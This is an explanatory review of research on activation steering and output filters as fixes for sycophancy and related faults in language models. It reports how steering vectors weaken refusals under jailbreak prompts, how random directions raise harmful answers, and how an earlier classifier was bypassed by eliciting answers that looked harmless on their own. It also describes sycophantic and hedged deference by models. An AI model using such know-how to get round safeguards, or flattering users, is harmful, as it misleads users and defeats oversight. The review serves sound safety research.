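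Steering may have reduced correct agreement by somewhat more than 14%, since Buchan also reports a 20% drop for the correct side of all six hard-fact topics. The 14% figure seems to leave out the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, because the other five topics average exactly 95.7%. The model had accepted that statement only 55% of the time before steering. On either figure, the steered model was less likely to confirm that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real.

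The usual one-sided test, which gives the model false claims and counts how often it agrees, would not have detected this. Llama-3-8B hardly ever agreed that the Earth was flat, so its score on that item was near zero before steering and stayed there. The tester would see sycophancy fall on matters of taste but not change on matters of fact, and might conclude that the vector was precise. The harm appears only when the user says something true. One-sided tests can also make a settled preference look like sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books.

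Steering can also do harm where there is little sycophancy to correct. When Buchan replaced the casual-friend prompt with a neutral one, the model's agreement on three of the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering. With the neutral prompt, adding the vector at half the earlier strength reduced correct agreement on three hard facts from 100% to 70%. The same vector reduced it only to 97% with the casual prompt and to 93% with a prompt that asked for an expert's honest assessment. These percentages are rough, since each comes from about 30 answers. But the risk matters because developers who steer a deployed model usually do so in every conversation, including the many with little sycophancy to correct.

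Agreement on the sycophantic topics also seems to have been easier to reduce by steering. For each topic, Buchan took the lower of the two agreement rates as a measure of how readily the model agreed with anything. This measure closely predicted the effect of steering, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. The main exception was the ethics of zoos. The model agreed with both sides most of the time, but steering reduced its agreement by 24%, not the predicted 72%. A developer could use this measure to guess which answers steering will change, but not whether the changes will be improvements.

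### Can a vector spare correct agreement?

Buchan's result seems to contradict Vennemeyer and colleagues, who steered sycophantic agreement while leaving genuine agreement almost unchanged. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. The two kinds of agreement separate only towards the middle of the network, and Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering became selective only from about layer 20 of Qwen3-30B. Buchan steered at layer 8 because steering there had the largest effect. But Buchan's vector was also unselective at layer 16, halfway through the model, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

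The choice of examples seems at least as important. Buchan contrasted agreement with disagreement, which does not separate agreeing with a truth from agreeing with a mistake. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrasted sycophantic agreement with other answers that included genuine agreement, so agreement alone did not mark an example as sycophantic. Neither study built both vectors for the same model at the same layer, which would be the obvious test.

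To build a better contrast, with genuine agreement on the other side, the developer must know which users are right. That is easy when the user makes a claim about arithmetic or capital cities, but much harder when they say that their business plan is ready or that their sister has treated them badly.

Buchan instead concludes that a distinction can be readable from a model's activations without being "writable" by adding a vector. The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement occupied distinct regions at layer 8, with a similarity of 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 for random divisions of the same data. But the steering vector overlapped about equally with both regions. The evidence that the distinction is readable is weaker than it looks, because the sycophantic answers were mostly about pets, drinks and seasons and the factual ones about science and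 history. This difference in topic would probably produce two regions even if the model represented both kinds of agreement in the same way.

### A direction that disappeared under testing

Some apparent steering directions do not exist. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested whether they could predict when a model would abandon a correct answer. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and objected to each answer in one of four ways. Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama 43.1%.

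Qwen changed its answer more often when asked "Are you sure?" (49.7%) than when told that the answer was upsetting (37.7%). Llama showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 37.8% and 52.4% respectively. A developer who collected examples with only one kind of objection could therefore miss the kind that affects the model most.

The researchers then built a difference-of-means vector from the activations just before the second answer, comparing cases where the model switched with cases where it kept its first answer. They measured how well the vector separated the two groups by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.81 in a pilot with Qwen and 0.71 in the full experiment with Llama. Both figures come from testing the vector on the examples used to build it, so they are weaker evidence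 of a real direction than they appear.

A steering vector can appear to separate two groups of examples even if somebody assigned the labels by tossing a coin. An activation contains so many numbers that two small groups will differ in many of them by chance. In the pilot, each activation had 1,536 numbers, and there were only 52 examples. Each example also contributes to its own group's average, so the vector points slightly towards that example's quirks, and the example then scores well on it.

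Cross-validation avoids this by building the vector from some of the data and testing it on the rest. Aamir and Bin Adil held out whole questions, because several examples about the same question share most of their text. The pilot's score fell to 0.53. The full experiment, which had several hundred examples in each model, gave these results:

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on the examples used to build the vector | 0.62 | 0.71 |
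| Tested on held-out questions | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Upper limit expected from shuffled labels | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Control direction, held-out questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Qwen's score is barely above what meaningless labels could produce, and Llama's is below it. Neither came near 0.70, the minimum the researchers set in advance for a usable direction. As a control, they used the same procedure to find a direction for whether the user had objected at all, and it worked perfectly in both models. That rules out a broken procedure, but an objection is easy to detect because it adds a whole turn of text to the conversation, so the control doesn't show how well the method would find a subtler signal.

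The null result applies to two very small models, one word position and one kind of vector. A direction might exist in larger models or other components, or the behaviour might be represented nonlinearly. The researchers did not test steering because they had planned to do so only if the direction passed the first test. The finding is most useful as a warning that a vector built from a few dozen examples of a vague behaviour can look convincing when it has captured almost nothing. Developers cannot detect this problem without held-out testing.

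### Steering a few attention heads

The residual stream at any layer is a sum that includes the output of every attention head in earlier layers, so a signal carried by a few heads could be hard to isolate. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on different parts of Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B to recognise when a model dropped a correct answer after the user doubted it, then steered with the direction each classifier had learned. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong after the user objected.

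| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Steering selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Random vector in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |

In Gemma, the classifier for the residual stream was 99.6% accurate, but steering with its direction did not reduce the reversals. In Llama, steering the residual stream seemed to help, though a random vector in the attention heads helped slightly more. Only steering selected heads clearly beat the random vector in both models. These heads attended strongly to the user's objection and to the model's own apology.

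The reported accuracies suggest that the models did not achieve this result by keeping every first answer. By subtraction, unsteered Gemma corrected a wrong first answer after an objection on about 11% of all questions, and steered Gemma did so on about 18%. For Llama the figures are roughly 12% and 11%. Steering the heads therefore seems to have helped the models keep correct answers without making them stick to wrong ones. Nobody has yet tested this method with Buchan's two-sided questions.

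The researchers also tried the same heads on two other question sets, and the benefits were mostly smaller. Gemma's reversals fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of science questions. Llama's fell by 5 to 7 points on each set, and on MMLU the instruction to stay truthful worked just as well. All of these tests involve factual questions and a user who expresses doubt, so they can't show whether the same heads matter for praise or one-sided framing.

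Genadi and colleagues' classifier reached 99.6% accuracy, while Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable direction, but the two studies used different models and methods and tested different things. Genadi and colleagues' examples include the model's second answer, often with an apology, so their classifier may be recognising text in which the model has already given in. Aamir and Bin Adil looked, before the model had written anything, for signs that it would give in.

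### Detecting a behaviour and changing it

If a good detector can be a poor steering vector, a developer can't choose a vector by how well it detects. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared detection and steering in Llama-3.1-8B. They used both difference of means and logistic regression, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, to obtain directions for deception, sycophancy, and awareness that a situation is high-stakes.

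For the first two behaviours, logistic regression gave the best detector on unfamiliar data and difference of means gave the best steering vector. In high-stakes conversations, for example, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.74 for the best difference-of-means detector. But when the researchers added each direction at double strength, the difference-of-means direction had about four times the effect. For sycophancy, difference of means was instead the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.88, and a form of logistic regression that learns which words to focus on steered best.

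Bajwa and Poesio think this reversal may come from their data. The sycophantic and honest replies were nearly identical sentences that differed only in the final word or so, such as the name of a country. Averaging a direction over the whole reply dilutes that difference, which a direction focused on the right word would keep. The best detector used only the last word, and the researchers never steered with it. The reversal therefore shows that the best method can depend on the wording of the examples, but not that sycophancy is unusual.

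Whether steering works also depends on how it is measured. The main measure was whether steering changed the model's judgement of a written conversation, such as whether the assistant in it had been sycophantic. When the researchers had the steered model write its own replies and another language model score them, the behaviour hardly changed in most cases. The clearest exceptions both involved difference of means. At double strength, it raised the score for high-stakes behaviour from 4.1 to 7.5 out of ten, though only on prompts like those used to build the direction. At standard strength, it raised the sycophancy score for replies to arithmetic questions from about 1 to 9.4, but their coherence dropped to 4.2, and the model's judgement of written conversations moved the opposite way. All of these experiments tried to produce a behaviour that the model was not showing, so they offer no direct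 evidence about whether steering can remove one.

They found that detection worked best at layer 19, but steering affected the model's judgement most at layers 6 to 10, close to the layer that Buchan found most effective in a related model. If the model still represents sycophantic and genuine agreement in nearly the same way at that depth, as Vennemeyer and colleagues' models did, a developer who tries to remove sycophancy by steering at the layer with the strongest effect will tend to pick one where steering also reduces correct agreement.

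### Borrowing a vector from a role

Kelkar and colleagues used steering vectors built without examples of sycophancy. Other researchers had published vectors for a large library of roles, computing each one by comparing a model's activations while playing the role with its activations as an ordinary assistant. Kelkar and colleagues took the vectors for three critical roles (the skeptic, the judge and the devil's advocate) and compared them with a vector built from about 2,000 labelled examples of sycophantic and honest answers. The test gave the model a user's view on a philosophical question and two possible answers, one of which matched the view.

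On average, the role vectors had 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen3-32B. The effect is the change in how strongly the model favours the agreeing answer, which doesn't always change the answer it chooses. In Qwen, the targeted vector lowered the rate of sycophantic choices from 84% by 20.9 percentage points, the skeptic vector by 18.1 and the judge vector by only 4.4. Random vectors also had a sizeable effect on how strongly Qwen favoured agreement, so part of the 98% may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The Gemma result is more convincing because random vectors barely affected that model.

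The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the targeted vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. Two very different directions can therefore reduce the same behaviour. This fits Jain and colleagues' results, which suggest that a model has several routes to the same answer. The routes may not be separate, though, since both vectors could affect the same mechanism in a later layer.

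Kelkar and colleagues also checked that the critical roles did not make Qwen contradict everything. With the skeptic or judge vector, Qwen judged all eight true claims and all eight false ones correctly, as it did with no steering and with the targeted vector. With the devil's advocate vector, three answers were unclear. These results are reassuring, but eight true claims are too few to detect a drop like the one Buchan measured. A 14% drop would amount to about one wrong answer, which could easily fail to appear.

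The method is attractive for failures that nobody has specified, because finding the direction requires no description of the fault. A general disposition such as skepticism might reduce several forms of deference, including some that no developer has listed. But the researchers used examples of sycophancy to choose the strength of the steering, and sometimes its sign. Steering towards the roles of "scientist" and "contrarian" reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen the researchers had to steer away from them to reduce it. Conformist roles such as "peacekeeper" did not reliably increase sycophancy. A developer therefore cannot reliably predict a role's effect from its name, and for an unspecified failure would have no examples with which to check it.

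### The failures that remain

Even when steering lowers the overall rate of sycophancy, the remaining sycophantic answers may be of a different kind. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a benchmark of 420 prompts, each paired with a principled answer and a sycophantic one. The model must choose the better answer, and the benchmark sorts its mistakes into four types: emotional reassurance in place of analysis, a preference for polite wording over better content, a preference for polished prose, and hedged sycophancy, which avoids disagreement through cautious or ambiguous language. In one hedging example, an exhausted employee asks whether their manager is right that working late every night is the only way to prove commitment. The sycophantic answer finds some truth in the manager's view and vaguely suggests a middle ground.

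The researchers built a vector for Qwen2.5-7B from one set of 45 prompts and tested it on another 45. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8%. Emotional reassurance fell from 47% to 18% of the mistakes, while hedged sycophancy rose from 27% to 64%.

These percentages come from very few answers. They are consistent with about 4 hedged mistakes out of 15 before steering and 7 out of 11 afterwards. If those counts are right, the number of hedged mistakes rose as well as their share, but a difference of three answers could easily be chance. The benchmark's standard procedure also has the model under test classify its own mistakes, so a change in how it applies the labels could look like a change in its behaviour.

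The shift is still plausible. In the worked example, steering removed the component that dominated the training pairs and left most of the other component, and open reassurance may have been easier for the vector to capture. What remained would also be harder to notice. When a judge model tried to identify Jain and colleagues' personas from their answers, it recognised the flattering one 72% of the time but the one that avoided conflict through cautious, hedged deference only 18.7% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among five options. Pandey and colleagues detected the increase in hedging only because their benchmark already had a category for it.

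## What new failures does steering introduce?

A steering vector may also change behaviours that the developer didn't mean to change. Buchan's vector for reducing sycophancy, for instance, made a model less willing to agree with users who were right. That side effect is closely related to sycophancy, but many others are less related to the behaviour the developer was targeting.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, listed 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, initiative and refusal of harmful requests. For each behaviour, they built a steering vector in each of three open-weight models. They kept a vector only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was built for, which left about 50 per model. They steered with each of these at five strengths, and a judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

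Between 33% and 50% of the pairs the researchers tested showed a statistically reliable side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 for each behaviour they steered. The typical effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range of steering strengths, but random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points. A single trade-off, between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation, so a developer who makes a model show more initiative will probably get longer explanations too. But about half of the reliable effects hardly changed when the researchers removed this pattern.

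### Why a vector for one trait moves others

Overlap between steering directions is the simplest explanation for side effects, but the similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects in Ong and colleagues' data. If the directions for two behaviours have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving an activation one unit along the first also moves it 0.3 units along the second. This similarity is the same whichever behaviour the developer steers, so it can't explain why the side effects can have opposite signs. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, yet steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with reliable effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs.

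Two steering vectors may barely overlap where the developer adds them and still affect the same behaviour, because later layers transform them. Let W be a matrix that approximates what those layers do to an activation, and let r be the direction used to measure a second behaviour after those layers. The side effect of a steering vector v on that behaviour is roughly (Wv)·r. If the developer instead steers the second behaviour and measures the first, both v and r change, so the side effect can differ in size or sign.

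A steering vector may also contain artefacts of the two sets of examples used to build it, such as a difference in length between them. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, found a less visible kind of artefact. They measured how abruptly a model's output responds to small changes in the steering vector, using the second derivative of a loss that scores the intended behaviour. In a few directions, the response was very abrupt and varied erratically between inputs. They attribute this mainly to how later layers amplify activations, regardless of the intended behaviour.

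Averaging example pairs doesn't filter these directions out. They held only 1–5% of a typical vector's squared length, but steering with that part alone worked against the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. Removing it barely changes the vector. Even when it holds 5% of the squared length, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is √(1 − 0.05), or about 0.975. Yet the cleaned vector steered open-ended writing better in all 25 conditions tested. Each vector came from only 20 pairs of examples, so part of the problem may be noise that a larger set would average away.

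Steering can also produce activations that ordinary prompts never do, and later layers, which learned to process activations from normal text, may handle these badly. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of answers that were alike except that one showed a trait and the other its opposite. Stronger steering towards the trait made the models favour the answer that showed it, until the effect levelled off. But the total probability of the two answers was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction, which suggests that the models were becoming less able to give any sensible answer.

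Xu and colleagues hypothesize that the decline occurs because steering moves activations away from the region they normally occupy. They assumed that such a region exists and that performance falls outside it, then showed that curves based on those assumptions fit the data closely. Small changes to the weights, scaled up in the same way, produced similar curves, so the risk is not limited to steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering in directions far from a model's usual output makes its writing collapse quickly. MMLU exam questions and perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is, often fail to detect this.

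### Which behaviours shift together

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested the side effects of steering on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text and inventing unsupported facts) and two kinds of bias (stereotyping and agreement with toxic statements). To test robustness, they also steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests. After each intervention, they measured the models' behaviour in the other areas, including social behaviours, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement.

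They compared five methods. Three used a difference of means, and two used the direction along which the examples varied most. The methods also differed in whether they added the direction or removed it, and in how many layers and word positions they changed. To summarise the side effects, the researchers took the root mean square of the changes on all datasets outside the target area:

E = √[(1/n) Σ (steered score − original score)²]

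The formula squares each change, so an improvement raises E as much as an equally large harm. Averaging can also hide a large shift. If one of 16 datasets changes by 40 percentage points and the rest stay the same, E is only 10 points.

Steering changed social behaviours and moral and political judgement most, with E above 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2%. Scores on social behaviours, which include sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation, fell by up to 76%. Removing refusal lowered accuracy on simple moral dilemmas by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left by up to 28% and Llama's to the right by up to 25%.

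Steering caused the most widespread side effects when it removed refusal, which no developer correcting a fault would want to do. When steering succeeded in reducing hallucination, it usually had few side effects, so the extreme figures exaggerate the risk of a typical correction. But steering was also less effective at correcting faults than at removing refusal. Steering against bias, for example, closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score.

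A developer couldn't have predicted these side effects from the target behaviour alone. Removing refusal made Llama much more likely to agree with toxic statements but had a negligible effect on Qwen-2.5-7B. Two methods meant to stop Llama from inventing facts had opposite effects on how often it contradicted a supplied text. Siu and colleagues suggest several explanations, which they present as conjecture because their data can't distinguish between them. A difference of means may suit behaviours with a sharp boundary, such as refusal, while the direction of greatest variation may capture more of a diffuse behaviour but also more unrelated material. Models may also pack more concepts into their activations than there are dimensions, in an arrangement that differs from model to model.

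Conditional steering, which changes the activations only when a prompt resembles a stored pattern, usually gave a better balance between the intended effect and the side effects. It worked poorly for bias because the test questions looked so much like ordinary prompts that steering switched on too often. Behaviours that can appear in almost any conversation, such as flattery, would probably cause the same problem.

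### Passing the usual checks

A correction may look precise only because the developer tested it under familiar conditions. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three kinds:

- *General specificity* means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities.
- *Control specificity* means that it preserves behaviour closely related to the target.
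- *Robust specificity* means that the related behaviour also survives a change in conditions, such as an adversarial prompt.

In their main experiment, the researchers tried to reduce overrefusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They also wanted the model to keep refusing harmful requests, which they tested first with plain requests and then with requests preceded by a jailbreak prompt. Four of the methods included harmful requests with proper refusals among their training examples. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, removed the direction for genuine refusal from its vector.

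The results for Llama-3.1-8B, on scales where 1 is best, were:

| Method | Answers harmless requests | MMLU | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference of means | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Supervised vector | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
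| Partial orthogonalisation | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

Every method made the model more willing to answer harmless requests, and none changed its MMLU score by a statistically significant amount. Most left its safety on plain harmful requests nearly intact. But with jailbreak prompts, its safety score fell by 0.19 to 0.30, or about 35–55% of its original value. For the three other models, the score fell by 0.05 to 0.18.

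To look for a cause, Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B in two dimensions. Harmful requests with jailbreak prompts lay close to harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region would therefore affect both kinds. The plot shows only the two main directions of variation at one layer, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

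In a second experiment, the researchers steered models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models still answered well without a document, but irrelevant documents misled them more often. In both experiments, the training examples changed the models' behavior more broadly than the developer intended, and the ordinary tests didn't reveal it. Adding jailbreak prompts to the tests would catch the problem in the first experiment, but as Goyal and Daumé note, tuning a vector against known attacks may not protect it against new ones.

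### Competing explanations for weaker refusals

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They measured the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Steering raised this share by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. The change was usually below 15 points on plain harmful requests but often exceeded 30 with jailbreak prompts.

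The proposed explanation for the changes is overlap with the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Vectors that pointed against this direction tended to raise attack success, while those that pointed along it tended to lower attack success. The overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest. The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, so the 85% figure is less reliable than it looks.

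The researchers then removed the overlapping part from each vector. If the overlap were the whole cause, this should have nearly eliminated the effect on attack success, but in the five larger models the effect shrank by only about 15–25% on average. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the removed part. The overlap might also be partly a marker of some other property that raises attack success.

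Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, offer stronger evidence that overlap is not the only way steering causes new failures. When they steered models in random directions, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Across 100 harmful requests and 1,000 random directions, the average was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The steering strength they used on Llama lowered its MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point.

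In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a random direction barely overlaps with any particular one. Korznikov and colleagues also tested directions for recognisable, mostly harmless concepts, taken from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into such concepts. On average, these produced harmful answers at a similar rate to random directions, and the ones that weakened refusal had almost no similarity to the refusal direction. The researchers suggest that steering disturbs the middle layers while the model is still computing whether to refuse.

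Both explanations could be right. Li, Fastowski and colleagues' vectors differed widely in how much they overlapped with refusal, so overlap could predict their effects. When every vector has almost no overlap, something else must explain any differences, plausibly activations outside the normal range. Korznikov and colleagues steered strongly, adding a vector to Llama that was three-quarters as long as the average activation. Ong and colleagues also found that vectors with little similarity to the refusal direction were no safer than others. A developer therefore can't conclude that a vector is safe just because it overlaps little with refusal.

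Adding the sycophancy vector generally made attacks succeed more often, so subtracting it to reduce flattery might strengthen refusal. But in the same study, a vector that pointed along the refusal direction also made models refuse many more harmless requests, and subtracting the sycophancy vector might do the same.

### Adding the vector during training

In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, then removes it before anyone uses the model. Lambert explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't have to move in the trait's direction to fit the training data. Suppose the data are slightly sycophantic, and fitting them requires a shift of one unit along the sycophancy direction. Without the vector, training changes the weights until they produce the whole shift. If the vector supplies 0.7 units, the weights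 need to supply only 0.3, and only that 0.3 remains after the vector is removed.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, found that on clean training data the method lowered sycophancy and hallucination to about zero and hardly changed MMLU scores. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (November 2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, asked whether it also left refusal unchanged. They tested three models fine-tuned on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination, using steering strengths from 0 to 3 and three safety benchmarks.

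Tests of general knowledge and coherence did not reveal these failures. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of steering strengths, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly. The table shows the results for the hallucination vector, with attack success measured on HarmBench, one of the safety benchmarks.

| Model | Hallucination score at strength 3 | Attack success without steering | Attack success at strength 3 |
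|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering barely reduced hallucination but changed refusal substantially. Most of the change in refusal happened at steering strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. The contrast may be partly an effect of the scale, since a moderate reduction in the underlying tendency can barely change a score that is near its maximum.

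The shift made these models safer, but they were compared with a poor baseline. Without steering, attacks on Llama succeeded 61% of the time after training on the hallucination data and only 8% of the time after training on the sycophancy data. The hallucination data had probably weakened the model's refusals, and the vector may have prevented some of that damage.

With the sycophancy vector, safety changed less, and the results differed between benchmarks. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while unsafe answers on another benchmark, XSTest, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench ended where it had started, but unsafe answers on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once and give no confidence intervals, so the small changes could easily be noise. The drops with the hallucination vector are too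 large and too consistent across the models to dismiss as noise.

### Can a developer remove the side effects?

In August 2026, Li and Kasneci replied in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* that a vector's damage to safety can be separated from its useful effect. Their method searches for the single direction whose removal from the vector best restores refusal, rather than assuming that the standard refusal direction causes the damage. The cleaned vector must still produce nearly the same answers on prompts about the steered trait, and it must not cause more refusals of harmless requests.

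They tested vectors for three traits, including power-seeking and self-awareness, on plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak attack. The average attack success, in per cent, was:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

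On average for each model, the repaired vectors had 88–113% of the original effect on the steered trait. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests hardly changed, but refusals of borderline requests rose by up to about four percentage points compared with the original vector. The repair also worked against three kinds of attack that were not used in the search. This is good evidence that steering need not weaken refusal, at least for these traits and models.

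But the developer has to know that refusal is at risk. The search scores each candidate direction by the probability of words such as "cannot" in answers to harmful requests. If a vector also made a model more likely to flatter anxious users, that score would not reflect it. The limit on changes to the steered trait wouldn't help either, because it compares the repaired vector with the original one, which already has the side effect.

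One of Li and Kasneci's own experiments shows that a property can get worse when the search doesn't measure it. With the complete method, Llama refused harmless requests slightly less often than it did without steering. When the researchers removed the limit on such refusals, the search improved refusal of harmful requests but raised the refusal rate for harmless ones, which it no longer measured, to 13.2 percentage points above the unsteered level.

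Ong and colleagues' forecasting method covers more behaviours, but developers must also name each one. It uses the formula (Wv)·r to predict side effects before steering, and for the largest predicted effects it got the direction of change right 68–78% of the time. To obtain r for a behaviour, the developer needs ordinary answers that a judge has scored for that behaviour. The method can therefore predict changes in a behaviour that nobody knows how to steer, but only if a person or an automated search for side effects has already identified that behaviour.

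A more general safeguard is to limit how much steering changes the model on ordinary prompts. In their standard setting, Siu and colleagues rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on a set of everyday instructions. Without this filter, the side effects of steering refusal or hallucination often more than doubled. The filter doesn't target a particular behaviour, so it could protect a property that nobody measures. But it checks only the first word of each answer, and only on the instructions in the set. A model could pass even if it became manipulative later in its answers, or only with distressed users.

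## Can an output filter catch a failure that no single answer shows?

An output filter doesn't change the model's activations, so it can't cause the side effects that steering does. But it blocks some good answers and lets some bad ones through. How often it does so depends on how much of the failure shows in the text it examines.

### How a filter works

A filter needs a written policy, a classifier or judge model to apply it, and a threshold above which an answer counts as bad. To train the classifier, developers can use good and bad examples generated by a language model instead of answers labelled by people. The system can block or rewrite a bad answer, or take a milder step, such as sending it to a human reviewer or showing the user a warning.

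The policy has to describe acceptable answers as well as bad ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open-weight safety filter, points out that categories like self-harm and cyber abuse include legitimate uses, such as supporting victims or analysing an attack to defend against it. A list of forbidden categories therefore doesn't specify which answers a classifier should block.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how well filters can work. They screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written policy that allows, for example, help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly restricted chemicals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But it used 23.7%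 more computing power and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. It also checked questions and answers separately, so an attacker could get past it by eliciting an answer that looked harmless on its own.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that examines each answer together with its question. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to Claude's own activations, first screens every exchange using very little computation. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier, so the probe can raise many false alarms without the user noticing. The whole system adds only about 1% to the computation, and in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to break it. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal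 jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts working outside the bounty programme had found such strategies against an earlier two-stage version without the probe, so a determined attacker might still succeed.

The harm here is narrow, and the researchers could define it well enough to score. They counted an attack as harmful if the answer satisfied at least half as many checklist items as an unprotected model's answer. Even so, separating harmful queries from harmless ones took a lot of work. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. When the classifier flagged a query, the system passed it to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to exempt harmless uses, generated new training data and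 retrained the classifier, which reduced these switches by about 85%. The August 2026 version still blocks some queries that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. A developer can justify that margin when a missed case could help somebody build a biological weapon, but few users would accept an assistant that withheld every compliment in case it was flattery.

### What a single answer leaves out

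A diffuse behaviour may leave nothing in any one answer that is dangerous on its own, as instructions for making a nerve agent are. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured a pattern of this kind. About 1,500 people each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest or to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then discussed about two-thirds of the decisions with a chatbot before choosing. The researchers compiled a list of 201 considerations and had a language model record which of them the chatbot raised.

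With ordinary instructions, the chatbot was 28.7 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it favoured the user's leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised, or about five in eight, favoured that leaning. Someone reading a single conversation would have no grounds to object, since the better option may well have five good arguments for it and three against. A reader can detect the slant only by comparing conversations with users who leaned in opposite directions.

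*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) makes a similar comparison one case at a time. The model first assesses an opinion or action as if it belonged to a stranger, then responds to the person whose opinion or action it is. Sycophancy is the shift in stance between the two answers, so neither answer shows it alone. A filter could run the same check by generating a second answer, but only for a failure that somebody had already defined as a shift of this kind.

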